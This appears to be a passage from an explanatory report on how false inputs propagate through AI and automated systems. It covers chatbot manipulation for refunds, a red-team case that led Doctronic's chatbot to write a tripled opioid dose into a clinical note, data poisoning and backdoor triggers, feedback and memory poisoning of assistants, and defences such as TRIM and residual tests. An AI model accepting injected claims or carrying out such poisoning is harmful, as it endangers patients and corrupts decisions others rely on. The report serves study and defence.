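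Customers can also try to talk a chatbot into a refund or upgrade they aren't entitled to. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tried 100 manipulative messages on five models across ten kinds of customer service. The messages succeeded about 56% of the time with airline support but no more than 6% with a healthcare portal or a second-hand marketplace. Success rates by model ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Requests broken into harmless-looking parts worked more than twice as often as open attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. However, the study used only about ten messages for each kind of service and tested only the chatbot's first reply. The chatbots had no tools, so a success meant that the model had agreed to something, not that it had paid out money.

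Evidence on insurance and lending is less direct. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), six models were right 74% to 80% of the time about whether to pay a claim, and became less reliable when the facts of a claim changed. This suggests that a false claim would enter a process that already makes many mistakes, though the study didn't test dishonest claimants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example of a model rejecting a loan application full of grammatical errors and approving one in flawless English with the same financial details. One example can't show how often this happens, but an applicant could exploit such a bias without stating anything false.

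### Would a human clinician do better?

No study seems to have tested clinicians and chatbots on the same lies, but the evidence suggests that clinicians are poor at detecting them. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which six actors went to a treatment centre and pretended to have post-traumatic stress disorder. The clinicians didn't detect them at first. After learning that some patients were faking, they caught half of the actors but also misjudged 57% of the genuine patients. These judgments were slightly less accurate than chance. The sample of actors was very small, but *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* reports a similar result, an average accuracy of 54%, for professionals whose work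 involves detecting lies.

Making clinicians more suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. Niesten and colleagues gave 42 psychologists and psychiatrists a written case that fitted a common stereotype of someone faking symptoms. They then saw two test results suggesting the symptoms were genuine, but their suspicion barely changed.

A clinician's advantage over a chatbot probably comes from being able to examine the patient, order a blood test or look up an old prescription, rather than from being better at detecting lies. None of these checks depends on the patient's honesty. Limited to a text conversation, clinicians might do no better than the models in MedDialBench.

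How much this matters depends on how often people deceive chatbots for gain, which none of these medical experiments measured. Surveys give some idea of how people behave with other people. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 81% of patients admitted withholding relevant information from clinicians. In *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain*, about a third of participants said they had faked symptoms at some point. According to *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, estimates of faking range from about 5% of patients in ordinary clinical samples to over 50% in legal settings, and the most common motive is sick leave.

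People may be more or less honest with a machine than with a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated more when dealing with a machine, and those who intended to cheat preferred the machine. But Mittal and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tell a computer more because they are less afraid of being judged. Both could happen in the same clinic, where a chatbot might get more honest answers from embarrassed patients and more lies from patients who want a prescription.

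## How does one false input spread through a chain of systems?

Suppose a patient at the imaginary clinic hides a penicillin allergy, and the chatbot writes "Allergies: none" in its summary. The model that recommends treatment may check that the field isn't blank and that the drug doesn't conflict with any listed allergy. Both checks pass, although the only source for that entry was the patient, who wanted a prescription.

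In a *multi-stage manipulation* attack, a false input to one component becomes a trusted input to the next. Each component usually checks the form of its data, such as whether a number falls within a normal range, but its designers rely on an earlier component to have checked that the data is true. If the designers of every component do this, no component checks whether the data is true.

An error can shrink or grow as it moves along the chain, so the size of a forecast error is a poor guide to the harm. The harm depends on the decision that follows. Let $y$ be the true demand for electricity, $\hat y$ the forecast, $d(\hat y)$ the decision an operator makes on the basis of that forecast, and $C(d, y)$ the cost of decision $d$ when demand turns out to be $y$. The harm is then

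$$H = C\big(d(\hat y),\, y\big) - C\big(d(y),\, y\big).$$

If the false forecast leads to the same decision as the true one, $H$ is zero, however wrong the forecast is.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 megawatts available and starts a reserve plant only if the forecast exceeds that. On a mild day, demand is 800 megawatts and an attacker raises the forecast to 900. The error is 100 megawatts, but the reserve plant stays off either way. On a cold day, demand is 1,005 megawatts and the attacker lowers the forecast to 995. This error is only 10 megawatts, but the operator leaves the plant off and is 5 megawatts short. An attacker who can make only small changes would do best to wait for a day when demand is close to the available supply.

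### From false weather data to a failed restoration

After a blackout, an operator can't reconnect everyone at once, because generation has to match demand at every moment. A planning program therefore decides which switches to close at each stage and how much power each generator should supply. The program needs a demand forecast, which depends on weather data from outside suppliers. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* simulates an attack on that weather data and traces the error's effect on the restoration.

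The forecasting model uses the previous 72 hours of demand and four weather variables, so the attacker has 288 weather values to choose from. If $X$ is the true table of inputs and $\tilde X$ is the altered one, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\tilde X}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde X),\, y_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde X_{ij} - X_{ij}| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i, j.$$

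Here $f$ is the forecasting model, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the attacker's own estimate of demand, perhaps from past records, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the model's forecast and that estimate. The gradient shows which way to move each value, as in the attacks on weather models, but each round changes only the few values with the largest gradients. A black-box attacker would need 576 queries per round to estimate the gradient, two for each weather value.

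The researchers tested the attack on a modified version of the IEEE 123-node feeder, a standard model of a local power network. The planner split the network into four *microgrids*, sections that each run on their own generators, and restored each one in two to four stages. The researchers falsified the demand forecasts at seven points in the network and checked whether the resulting plans would work with the true demand. The table gives the smallest number of altered weather values that made each restoration fail.

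| Microgrid | Weather values altered | Stage that failed | Demand left without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | Third | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | Third | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | Second | 81.0% |

The attack reselects which values to alter in each round, so it could alter more values over many rounds than the table suggests.

The fourth microgrid is an example of a small error near a limit. In a run with eight altered values, the first-stage forecast was 648 kilowatts, and true demand was 669. One generator in each microgrid can adjust its output to match demand, and it covered the missing 21 kilowatts. In the second stage, the forecast was 2,822 kilowatts and true demand was 2,844, an error of less than 1%. But from the second stage on, that generator can change its output only at a limited rate, because a sudden change could disturb the grid's frequency. According to the researchers'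 figures, it supplied 21 kilowatts more than planned, which was 1 kilowatt too little. A failure at this stage leaves four fifths of the microgrid's demand without power.

The false forecasts changed how much power the plan assigned to the generators, but not the order in which it closed switches and reconnected customers. An operator who checked only that order would have found no difference from a plan based on an untampered forecast.

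The plan was fragile even without an attacker. The researchers assumed that the forecast would be accurate if nobody interfered, but real forecasts for such a small area can easily be wrong by more than 1%. Demand after a blackout is especially hard to predict because heaters and fridges that have been off all start together. In the study's model, homes reconnected in the morning briefly draw 2.33 times their normal power, which multiplies any error in the forecast of normal demand by the same factor. A real operator might cover a 1-kilowatt gap by leaving a building or two disconnected, but the simulation counts the whole stage as a failure. The study is therefore good evidence that a small forecast error can stop a tightly planned restoration, but weaker evidence that an attacker would cause many failures that ordinary errors wouldn't.

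### From false forecasts to a factory's electricity bill

Factories that buy power by the hour are more exposed to forecasting errors. Some make more of their product when electricity is cheap, store it, and make less when it is expensive, which is called *demand response*. They have to plan this before they know the prices, so they rely on a forecast. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* estimates how much false data would cost them.

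The chain starts with next-day forecasts of Germany's electricity demand, wind power and solar power. A neural network uses these and the previous day's prices to predict a price for each hour of that day. A scheduling program then finds the cheapest production plan that makes the required amount. Other models produce the demand, wind and solar forecasts, so a false weather reading could enter the chain a step earlier. The researchers altered those forecasts directly and gave the attacker white-box access to the price model.

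They compared two attacks. The *untargeted* attack pushes the predicted prices as far as it can from the original prediction, in any direction. The *mirror* attack tries to swap the cheap hours with the expensive ones. If $y_t$ is the original predicted price for hour $t$ and $\mu$ is the average for the day, the target price is

$$\mu - 3\,(y_t - \mu).$$

For example, if an hour's price was €10 below average, the target is €30 above average. Small changes to the inputs move the forecast only part of the way to that target.

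The *attack rate* is the most any input can change, measured in standard deviations, so a rate of 0.1 allows a change of about a tenth of the input's typical variation. The researchers considered changes above 0.1 easy for a person to notice. This limit is rough because they judged it from graphs of the altered data and did not test factory staff or an automated detector.

The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the mirror attack, but the mirror attack cost the factories more. Suppose a factory has to run for one hour, either at night, when a megawatt-hour costs €40, or in the evening, when it costs €60. An untargeted attack lowers both predicted prices by €30, to €10 and €30. The factory still runs at night and pays €40. A mirror attack changes the predicted prices to €51 and €49. Each is wrong by only €11, but the factory now runs in the evening and pays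 €60.

The same reasoning works for a full day. If the factory uses $p_t$ megawatt-hours in hour $t$ at price $P_t$, and an attack adds the same amount $c$ to every predicted price, the predicted cost becomes

$$\sum_t (P_t + c)\,p_t = \sum_t P_t\,p_t + c\sum_t p_t.$$

A factory that has to make a fixed amount each day uses about the same total power whichever hours it runs. If an error shifts every hour's predicted price equally, it changes the predicted cost of every schedule by the same amount, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. This is only approximate for factories whose efficiency changes with their output. Much of the untargeted attack's error was harmless in this way, because it tended to shift the whole day's prices up or down.

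The next table shows the percentage of the demand-response saving that the mirror attack eliminated in simulations of four industrial processes in November 2024.

| Process | Saving without an attack | Loss at attack rate 0.1 | Loss at attack rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
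| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

At a rate of 0.1, every factory kept more than 90% of its saving. The largest loss, at the hydrogen plant, was about 0.6% of its electricity bill for the month. At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run steadily, but at that rate someone would probably have noticed the false data.

November is also a favourable month for the attacker. When the researchers repeated the test for the rest of 2024, the attack did less damage in summer because plentiful solar power shapes the day's prices so strongly that the attack struggled to reverse them. A real attacker would also rarely have the price model's parameters. However, the mirror attack is a simple rule that ignores a particular factory's storage and production limits. An attacker who designed the false data around those limits might do more damage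 without making larger changes.

### A tripled dose in a doctor's note

The chain sometimes ends with a person. Doctronic, a New York company, offers a medical chatbot and video appointments with its doctors. Before an appointment, the chatbot interviews the patient and writes a clinical note for the doctor. Doctronic also runs a pilot with the state of Utah in which an AI system renews prescriptions.

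*Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, published in March 2026 by Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI, describes an attack on Doctronic's public chatbot. The researchers used false claims about regulators' decisions to get the chatbot to accept triple the usual dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as the standard dose. The tripled dose then appeared in the note meant for the doctor as the AI system's recommendation, with no sign that it had come from the patient.

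A doctor would probably question a patient who asked for three times the normal dose, but has less reason to question the same dose in a formatted clinical note. The researchers demonstrated the chain only as far as the note. They didn't seek a prescription or involve a real consultation, so it is unknown whether a doctor would have missed the error.

The attack falls between fabrication and prompt injection. The false claims were about medical rules rather than the patient's symptoms, and the chatbot used them to guide its advice. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Mindgard founder Peter Garraghan attributes this to a general weakness of language models, which can't reliably separate data from instructions. Doctronic's two chief executives agreed that the weakness is general but denied that it put patients at risk.

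One of them, Matt Pavelle, gave several reasons. In Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, he said that licensed doctors review prescriptions before authorising them, and that all Doctronic programmes exclude controlled drugs such as OxyContin, whatever a conversation or note contains. He told MedCity News that the Utah system is built differently from the chatbot the researchers tested. It takes the drug from the patient's records, works from a fixed list of 190 drugs, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and can't change the dose. Garraghan replied that Mindgard couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

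Utah officials took a similar view to the company's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that the test found potential vulnerabilities, but describes "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The letter also confirms that the system may not handle controlled drugs, start new prescriptions or change a treatment plan.

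If the Utah system works as described, these replies answer the OxyContin finding for the pilot, because a false dose in a conversation can't affect a renewal if the software takes the dose from a record and refuses the drug anyway. The replies are less convincing about the note. Pavelle is right that a chatbot's text doesn't authorise a prescription, but Doctronic sends the note to doctors to inform their decisions, and the ban on controlled drugs wouldn't stop a false recommendation about a drug that isn't controlled.

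The Utah pilot also depends partly on what patients report. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the system to ask about new side effects and whether the drug is still working, and a prescription record can't reveal a side effect that the patient hides. The reviewing doctors might miss it too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that one or two doctors reviewed each case the system recommended for renewal in the first five months, and that in 97% of these cases at least one doctor considered renewal appropriate, given the information the system had gathered. This is encouraging about the system's judgement, but if the information was false, the doctor and the system would have made the same mistake. Doctronic also employs the doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

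Utah's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. By November 2026, it was still running, but the state had removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

### Where a later check could have caught the error

A later check helps only if it uses information that the false input hasn't already affected. In the power network, the false weather data became harder to question once the forecasting model converted them into kilowatts. Before that, someone could have compared them with another supplier's figures. The planner received only a demand forecast for each point in the network, and checking that forecast against the weather would have relied on the same false data.

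The first stage of the restoration offered a better check because it replaced part of the forecast with a measurement. In the fourth microgrid, true demand was already 3% above the forecast at that point. An operator who noticed this could have revised the forecast, or left some customers disconnected, before starting the second stage. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* mentions earlier work on larger networks that uses measurements from restored areas to update the forecast for the rest. But this wouldn't always help. In the second microgrid, the forecast was exactly right in the first stage and 3 kilowatts too high in the second, so the operator would have had no warning that the third stage would be 9 kilowatts short.

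At the factory, the false wind and solar forecasts distorted the price forecasts used to schedule production. The schedule showed only when to run the machines, so a manager had little reason to think about the wind. The researchers took their data from a public website run by Europe's grid operators, so a factory could download a second copy by another route and compare the two. This would reveal data altered on the way to the factory, but not data falsified before publication. The manager could later see from actual prices that the forecast had been wrong, but at an attack rate of 0.1, the extra cost might be too small to distinguish from that of ordinary forecasting mistakes.

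Doctronic's chatbot made the false dose look authoritative by writing it into the note as a recommendation. This error should have been the easiest of the three to catch, because a drug's standard dose is public information that can be checked without measuring anything or judging the patient's honesty. Comparing the dose with a drug database outside the conversation would have been enough, and Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system makes such comparisons. Even without a database, the chatbot could have recorded in the note that the claim about a new standard dose came from the patient, which would have given the doctor a reason to look it up.

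## Can false data or conversations corrupt the model itself?

If the imaginary clinic trains its model on old conversations, one patient's lie about an allergy can affect other patients' prescriptions. Data from sensors, phones and meters creates the same risk, because many developers regularly retrain their models on new data. The model makes predictions from incoming data, the operator stores that data, a training program adjusts the model to fit it, and the adjusted model makes predictions for everyone. Someone who falsifies the incoming data can therefore corrupt the model without access to the later steps.

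A false record in a training archive has no effect until the model is next retrained, but it can then affect every prediction until someone finds the record, removes it and trains the model again. By contrast, a false temperature reading fed into a forecast distorts it immediately, but stops mattering soon after true readings return. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, warned that an attacker with a few devices could send fake measurements to a medical service, which would then train on them and apply the model to a large group of patients.

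### How one record tilts a line

Suppose a forecaster has records from five winter days. Temperatures were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees below freezing, and heating used 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 megawatts, respectively. *Linear regression* fits a line to these records. A record's *residual* is the difference between its actual heating use and the line's prediction, and the method picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Here the line passes through all five records and rises by 10 megawatts for each degree below freezing.

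An attacker now changes the record for the coldest day from 50 megawatts to 0. This one false record makes the best-fitting line flat at 20 megawatts, so the model's predictions no longer depend on temperature. The next time it is 5 degrees below freezing, the model will predict 20 megawatts when heating needs 50.

In general, if the attacker changes record $i$ by $\Delta$, the slope changes by

$$\frac{(x_i - \bar x)\,\Delta}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2},$$

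where $x_i$ is that day's temperature and $\bar x$ is the average. For the coldest day this is $2 \times (-50)/10 = -10$, which cancels the original slope exactly. The same change to the middle day would lower the whole line by 10 megawatts and leave its slope alone. Records from extreme days are therefore the most useful ones to falsify.

The false record is also hard to pick out afterwards. It lies 20 megawatts below the flat line, and the true record for the fourth day lies 20 megawatts above it, so someone who wanted to discard the worst-fitting record would have to choose between them.

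### Warfarin doses

Real models have many more inputs, but an attacker can use a computer to search for the most damaging records. Jagielski and colleagues added false records to the training data, retrained the model, and measured its error on untampered data. They then adjusted the false records to increase this error, and repeated the process until the error stopped growing.

Researchers tried this on medical data used to predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from information such as their genes and other medicines. When 8% of the training data was false, the suggested dose changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients. When 20% was false, it changed by at least 359% for one in ten patients with the most affected type of regression. A faster attack needed only rough statistics about the training data and some queries to the model, but it usually did less damage.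 Attackers who designed their false records using a different sample of patients did about as well as those with the real training data.

These are old results for simple models, and the attack aimed to cause as much error as possible. A doctor would probably question a dose that had suddenly doubled, so an attacker may prefer a smaller, specific error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to cause one in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*. The attacker decides what the corrupted model should look like, then changes the training data step by step until retraining produces it. They simulated this on a model that detects lane changes from phone location data. However, their simulated attacker knows all the training data, which no single driver would.

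### Leaving out the records that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues also developed a defence called TRIM. It chooses the model and the records to trust at the same time. If the training set has $N$ records and the defender believes $n$ of them are true, the problem is roughly

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\; \sum_{i \in I} \big(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n,$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $I$ is the set of records to keep. This is a *trimmed loss*, because the records outside $I$ don't count towards the error. In the five-day example with $n = 4$, leaving out the false record gives an error of zero, and leaving out any other record gives a larger one.

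A computer can try every choice of records when there are only five, but not when there are thousands. TRIM therefore starts with a random set of $n$ records and fits a model to it. It then selects the $n$ records with the smallest residuals from the full data, fits the model again, and repeats these steps until the error stops changing. In the tests, its error was within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. Older methods for ignoring outliers did much worse, and sometimes worse than no defence, because the attack's false records resembled real ones.

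The main difficulty with TRIM is that the defender has to estimate how many records are false. If the estimate is too low, some false records stay in. If it is too high, TRIM removes true ones, probably including unusual cases such as the coldest days, when an accurate forecast matters most.

TRIM can also end up keeping the wrong records. If it begins the five-day example by leaving out the fourth day, that day keeps having the largest residual, so TRIM never restores it and never removes the false record. Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If there is at most one false record for every five true ones, basic linear regression will have no more than 1.25 times its normal squared error on at least 80% of the true records. But the proof applies to the best possible choice of records, which TRIM's step-by-step procedure doesn't always find.

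*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested warfarin dosing again, with 2% false data. Even this amount meant fewer patients would get an acceptable dose. A defence called iTrim prevented a significant part of the harm.

### Altered demand records

*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* takes a gentler approach to suspicious records. A record with a residual $r$ below some threshold $\tau$ pulls on the fitted line with strength $r$, as in ordinary regression. Above the threshold, the method's update rule works out to a pull of only

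$$\frac{\tau^4}{r^3}.$$

With a threshold of 2, a record that misses the line by 2 has a pull of 2, but one that misses by 10 has a pull of 0.016. Because the method never excludes a record completely, a true record that looks wrong at first, like the fourth winter day, can regain its influence as the line improves.

The researchers falsified up to 80% of the records of hourly electricity demand in New England from 2013 and 2014, trained a forecasting model on them, and tested it on data from 2015. Without an attack, the model's average error was about 4.1%, almost the same as for ordinary regression, so the protection reduced accuracy very little. They report that the model was substantially more robust under attack, but they support this only with graphs, and the paper is a draft whose conclusion is still a placeholder.

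Learning from data that was 80% false was easier in the simulation because the attacker picked records at random and changed them by random amounts. The false records therefore disagreed with one another, while the true ones still followed a common pattern. If an attacker instead raised most of the records by the same 20%, the false records would form a consistent pattern of their own, and no method could tell from the demand records alone which pattern was real.

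### A hidden trigger in a power network

An attacker can poison a model to create a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular pattern, or *trigger*. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) tested this on a model that detects and locates faults in a power network, using a simulation of the 123-node feeder.

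Researchers trained a second neural network to make small changes to readings from times when nothing was wrong. These altered readings kept their correct label, "no fault", so a person checking the labels would find no mistakes. The model trained on them learned to associate the changes with normal operation. When an attacker later made similar changes to readings from a real fault, the model tended to report no fault.

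The attack worked when 10% of the training samples contained the trigger, and it grew stronger when more of them did. Accuracy on clean data fell only from 0.87 to 0.84, a drop that an operator could easily blame on something else. But the attacker needed far more access than someone who only feeds the model false thermometer readings. Jean and Kuniyilh assumed that the attacker could take some part in training, see the model's errors, and alter readings from compromised equipment once the model was in use.

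### When devices send updates instead of readings

In *federated learning*, each phone or sensor trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting changes to the model. This protects privacy, but the server can't inspect the readings, so it can't use TRIM to remove false ones. A simple server averages the updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ from $n$ devices and adds the result to the old model $w$:

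$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i.$$

If there are 100 devices, an attacker who controls one can send an update 100 times larger than the intended change, and the average will contain the whole change. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each update. The attacker then needs more rounds of training or more devices, and could add Sybil devices cheaply. The server can also reject updates that differ sharply from the rest, but a phone with honest data from an unusual place may also send such an update.

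### Tay

The best-known example of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 as a program that would get smarter through conversation. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), the company found that Tay would repeat a message if a user wrote "repeat after me" before it.

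Users corrupt a model only if something they do changes what it later tells other people. These posts don't show that, because a program can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it. They are better evidence that Microsoft released a chatbot without blocking an obvious trick.

### Teaching false facts with votes

Many chatbots have buttons for rating answers, and some companies use the ratings in *preference training*, which makes highly rated answers more likely. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around an apparent safeguard, which is that users can't write the answers they rate.

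The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a positive rating whenever it chooses the false one. The attacker can also add an ordinary question on the same subject so that training links the false statement to that question. The attacker repeats this many times, and the ratings go into the next round of training along with other users' ratings.

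The random choice matters because an attacker can reward only answers that the model actually gives. Suppose there are just two possible answers and the false one has probability $p$. The attacker can reward it in a share $p$ of attempts, and each reward pushes its probability up by an amount that shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. In a simple model, the average push is proportional to

$$p(1-p),$$

which is greatest when the two answers are equally likely. This part of the attack also works on a large commercial model, since GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time.

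The researchers trained small open models with seven billion parameters on 2,000 items of feedback, 200 of which came from the attacker. One false claim was that an invented animal existed. In multiple-choice tests, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker had added the ordinary question. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company that checked only for an overall decline would not have noticed the attack.

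False financial news was easier to plant. The model chose it 34% of the time before the attack and about 81% afterward. Adding more honest feedback helped little. With 100 false items among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract that shift.

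The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The invented animal and the false news almost never affected its answers, even when 40% of 5,000 feedback items were false. When half of 10,000 items were false, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. With the original 200 false items, 60% of the model's programs left out a security check. The researchers suspect that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something new.

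They repeated the attack on the invented animal with DPO, another common training method. Their figures were about 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers, which do not seem comparable to the results with the first method, although they describe the effect that way.

The experiment is realistic in one important way, since the attacker uses only prompts and ratings, as in a commercial system. Other parts are less realistic. The researchers simulated the feedback logs, and a large company would collect far more than 10,000 ratings. It could also remove near-identical conversations or limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, though an attacker with many accounts could get around that limit. Hillel and colleagues couldn't test such safeguards. Their study shows that ratings can change what a model treats as true, but not that one user could do this to a major chatbot.

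Some chatbots learn from their conversations. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, cite earlier research in which a chatbot became toxic even though toxic messages made up only 1% of its training data. Their defence uses a filter to find such messages, replaces the replies with harmless ones, and trains the model to prefer the replacements to the originals. This worked even when the filter's ability to find one kind of toxic message had dropped by up to 85%, because the model generalised from the examples the filter did catch. However, the method depends on harmful messages being recognisable, and a polite lie about an allergy contains nothing toxic for the filter to find.

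### Checks before an update takes effect

A developer can also test each update before using it. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, followed false feedback through such checks. They attacked a system that improves a text file of instructions, which the model reads before every task. The system doesn't change the model's weights.

The model first attempts a batch of training tasks, and a program compares its results with reference answers. A language model then analyzes the failures and proposes edits to the instructions. The system merges and ranks these edits, keeps a few, and tests the revised instructions on separate validation tasks. It adopts them only if the score goes up.

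The attacker contributed tasks with a marker and false reference answers, aiming to create a rule that made the model give the attacker's answer whenever the marker appeared.

| Task | False training answers | False validation answers | Runs in which the exact rule persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 10 of 100 | None | 0 of 1 |
| Short questions | 10 of 100 | 5, 10 or 20 of 100 | 3 of 3 |
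| Short questions | 120 of 400 | None | 3 of 3 |
| Spreadsheets | 20 of 80 | None | 0 of 3 |
| Spreadsheets | 20 of 80 | 10 of 40 | 0 of 3 |

In the first row, the system wrote the attacker's rule several times, but validation rejected it because no file containing it scored higher than the current one. When some of the validation answers were also false, the rule gained points by matching those false answers, and the system adopted it.

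The third row is more worrying because all the validation answers were correct. With the finished instructions, the system gave the attacker's answer on all 200 test questions with the marker and on none of the 200 without it. In the one run with a direct comparison, the poisoned system got 169 of 200 ordinary questions right and an unpoisoned one got 171.

The rule passed because the system accepts or rejects a whole file at once. Koh and colleagues tested this by adding the rule and a useful edit separately, then together. The rule alone left the validation score at 17%, the useful edit alone raised it to 37.25%, and the two together raised it to 37.75%. Ordinary validation questions don't contain the marker, so a harmful rule doesn't lower the score and can be accepted along with a useful edit. Testing each edit separately might prevent this, but the researchers haven't yet evaluated that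 defence.

The spreadsheets were protected by an instruction rather than by validation. The system prompts the language model to write general advice and leave out specific values, so its edits omitted the exact text the attacker wanted. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, the attacker's rule appeared in all three runs. The limit on the number of edits then removed it in two of them. In the third, there were usually few enough edits to skip the ranking, and the rule persisted. Neither the instruction nor the edit limit was designed as a security measure, and both could also remove useful rules.

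Chance also played a part. In one run, 5 false answers among 50 were enough, while 20 among 200 failed in another. It is encouraging that false feedback can fail at several points, but the study doesn't establish how much is safe. It is also only indirect evidence about the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the feedback consisted of votes and changed the model's weights. A company could catch that attack by asking the trained model about the false fact, but it would have to guess which fact to ask about.

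Koh and colleagues undid the damage by deleting the rule from the file. The attacker's answer then disappeared completely, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same. If false data has changed the model's weights, there is no single sentence to delete, so a developer would probably have to restore an earlier version of the model or retrain it without the false data.

### False entries in an assistant's memory

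Many assistants now save notes about a user, such as preferences and past projects, and use them in later conversations. A false note can distort the assistant's answers for months without changing the model's weights. The harm is usually narrower than with a poisoned model because the note affects one user or organisation. The user can also often read and delete the note.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant such notes. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 real businesses, including health and finance companies and one that sold security products.

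These are documented attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many succeeded. Results varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported methods no longer worked on Microsoft's own assistant. Microsoft takes the number and variety of the attempts as a sign that the practice is already widespread.

Researchers' attacks suggest that storing a false memory in an assistant is easier than getting the assistant to act on it. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* describes GhostWriter, an attack from New Mexico State University that stored false memories about 98% of the time and later activated them about 60% of the time. An earlier attack, MINJA, used only ordinary queries and had success rates above 95% for storage and 70% for the attack as a whole. But TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites a January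 2026 paper noting that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions.

The delay makes these attacks hard to notice. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher on a study of 2,614 simulated attacks explains that some looked like normal behaviour until several interactions later. Tests that examined each step separately could miss them.

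At the clinic, a chatbot with a memory might save "no allergies" after the patient's first visit and never ask again. Correcting the note would protect that patient at the next visit. But if the clinic had already trained its model on the conversation, the correction wouldn't change what the model had learned from it.

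## When can false readings be detected or corrected?

Deleting a false record is easy once someone knows which record is false. The clinic can't identify it from its own notes if the patient is the only source. False readings are easier to detect in a power grid because it usually has more meters than it needs, and their readings have to agree with one another.

Suppose three meters measure the power on the same line, which is really 100 megawatts. If one meter reports 110, the operator can detect the disagreement and correct the false reading by going with the majority. If two report 110, the operator can still detect the disagreement, but the majority is wrong. If all three report 110, the readings agree and the operator can't detect the error. Going with the majority requires assuming that at most one meter is false, because readings of 100, 100 and 110 could also occur if the line really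 carried 110 and two meters were false.

### The residual test

Most meters on a grid measure different things, but physical laws connect their readings. Operators use these connections in *state estimation*, which works out a short list of unknowns that explains all the readings. In its simplest form, the measurement model is

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ readings, $x$ is the list of $n$ unknowns, and $e$ is ordinary measurement error. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the unknowns. With three meters on one line, $x$ is a single number and $H$ is a column of three ones.

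The least-squares estimate is the $\hat x$ that minimises the squared residuals, as in linear regression:

$$\hat x = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz,$$

where $W$ gives accurate meters more weight. For three equally good meters, this is just the average. If the combined length of the residuals, $\|z - H\hat x\|$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the operator concludes that some of the data is bad. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the operator can calculate which $\tau$ gives a chosen rate of false alarms.

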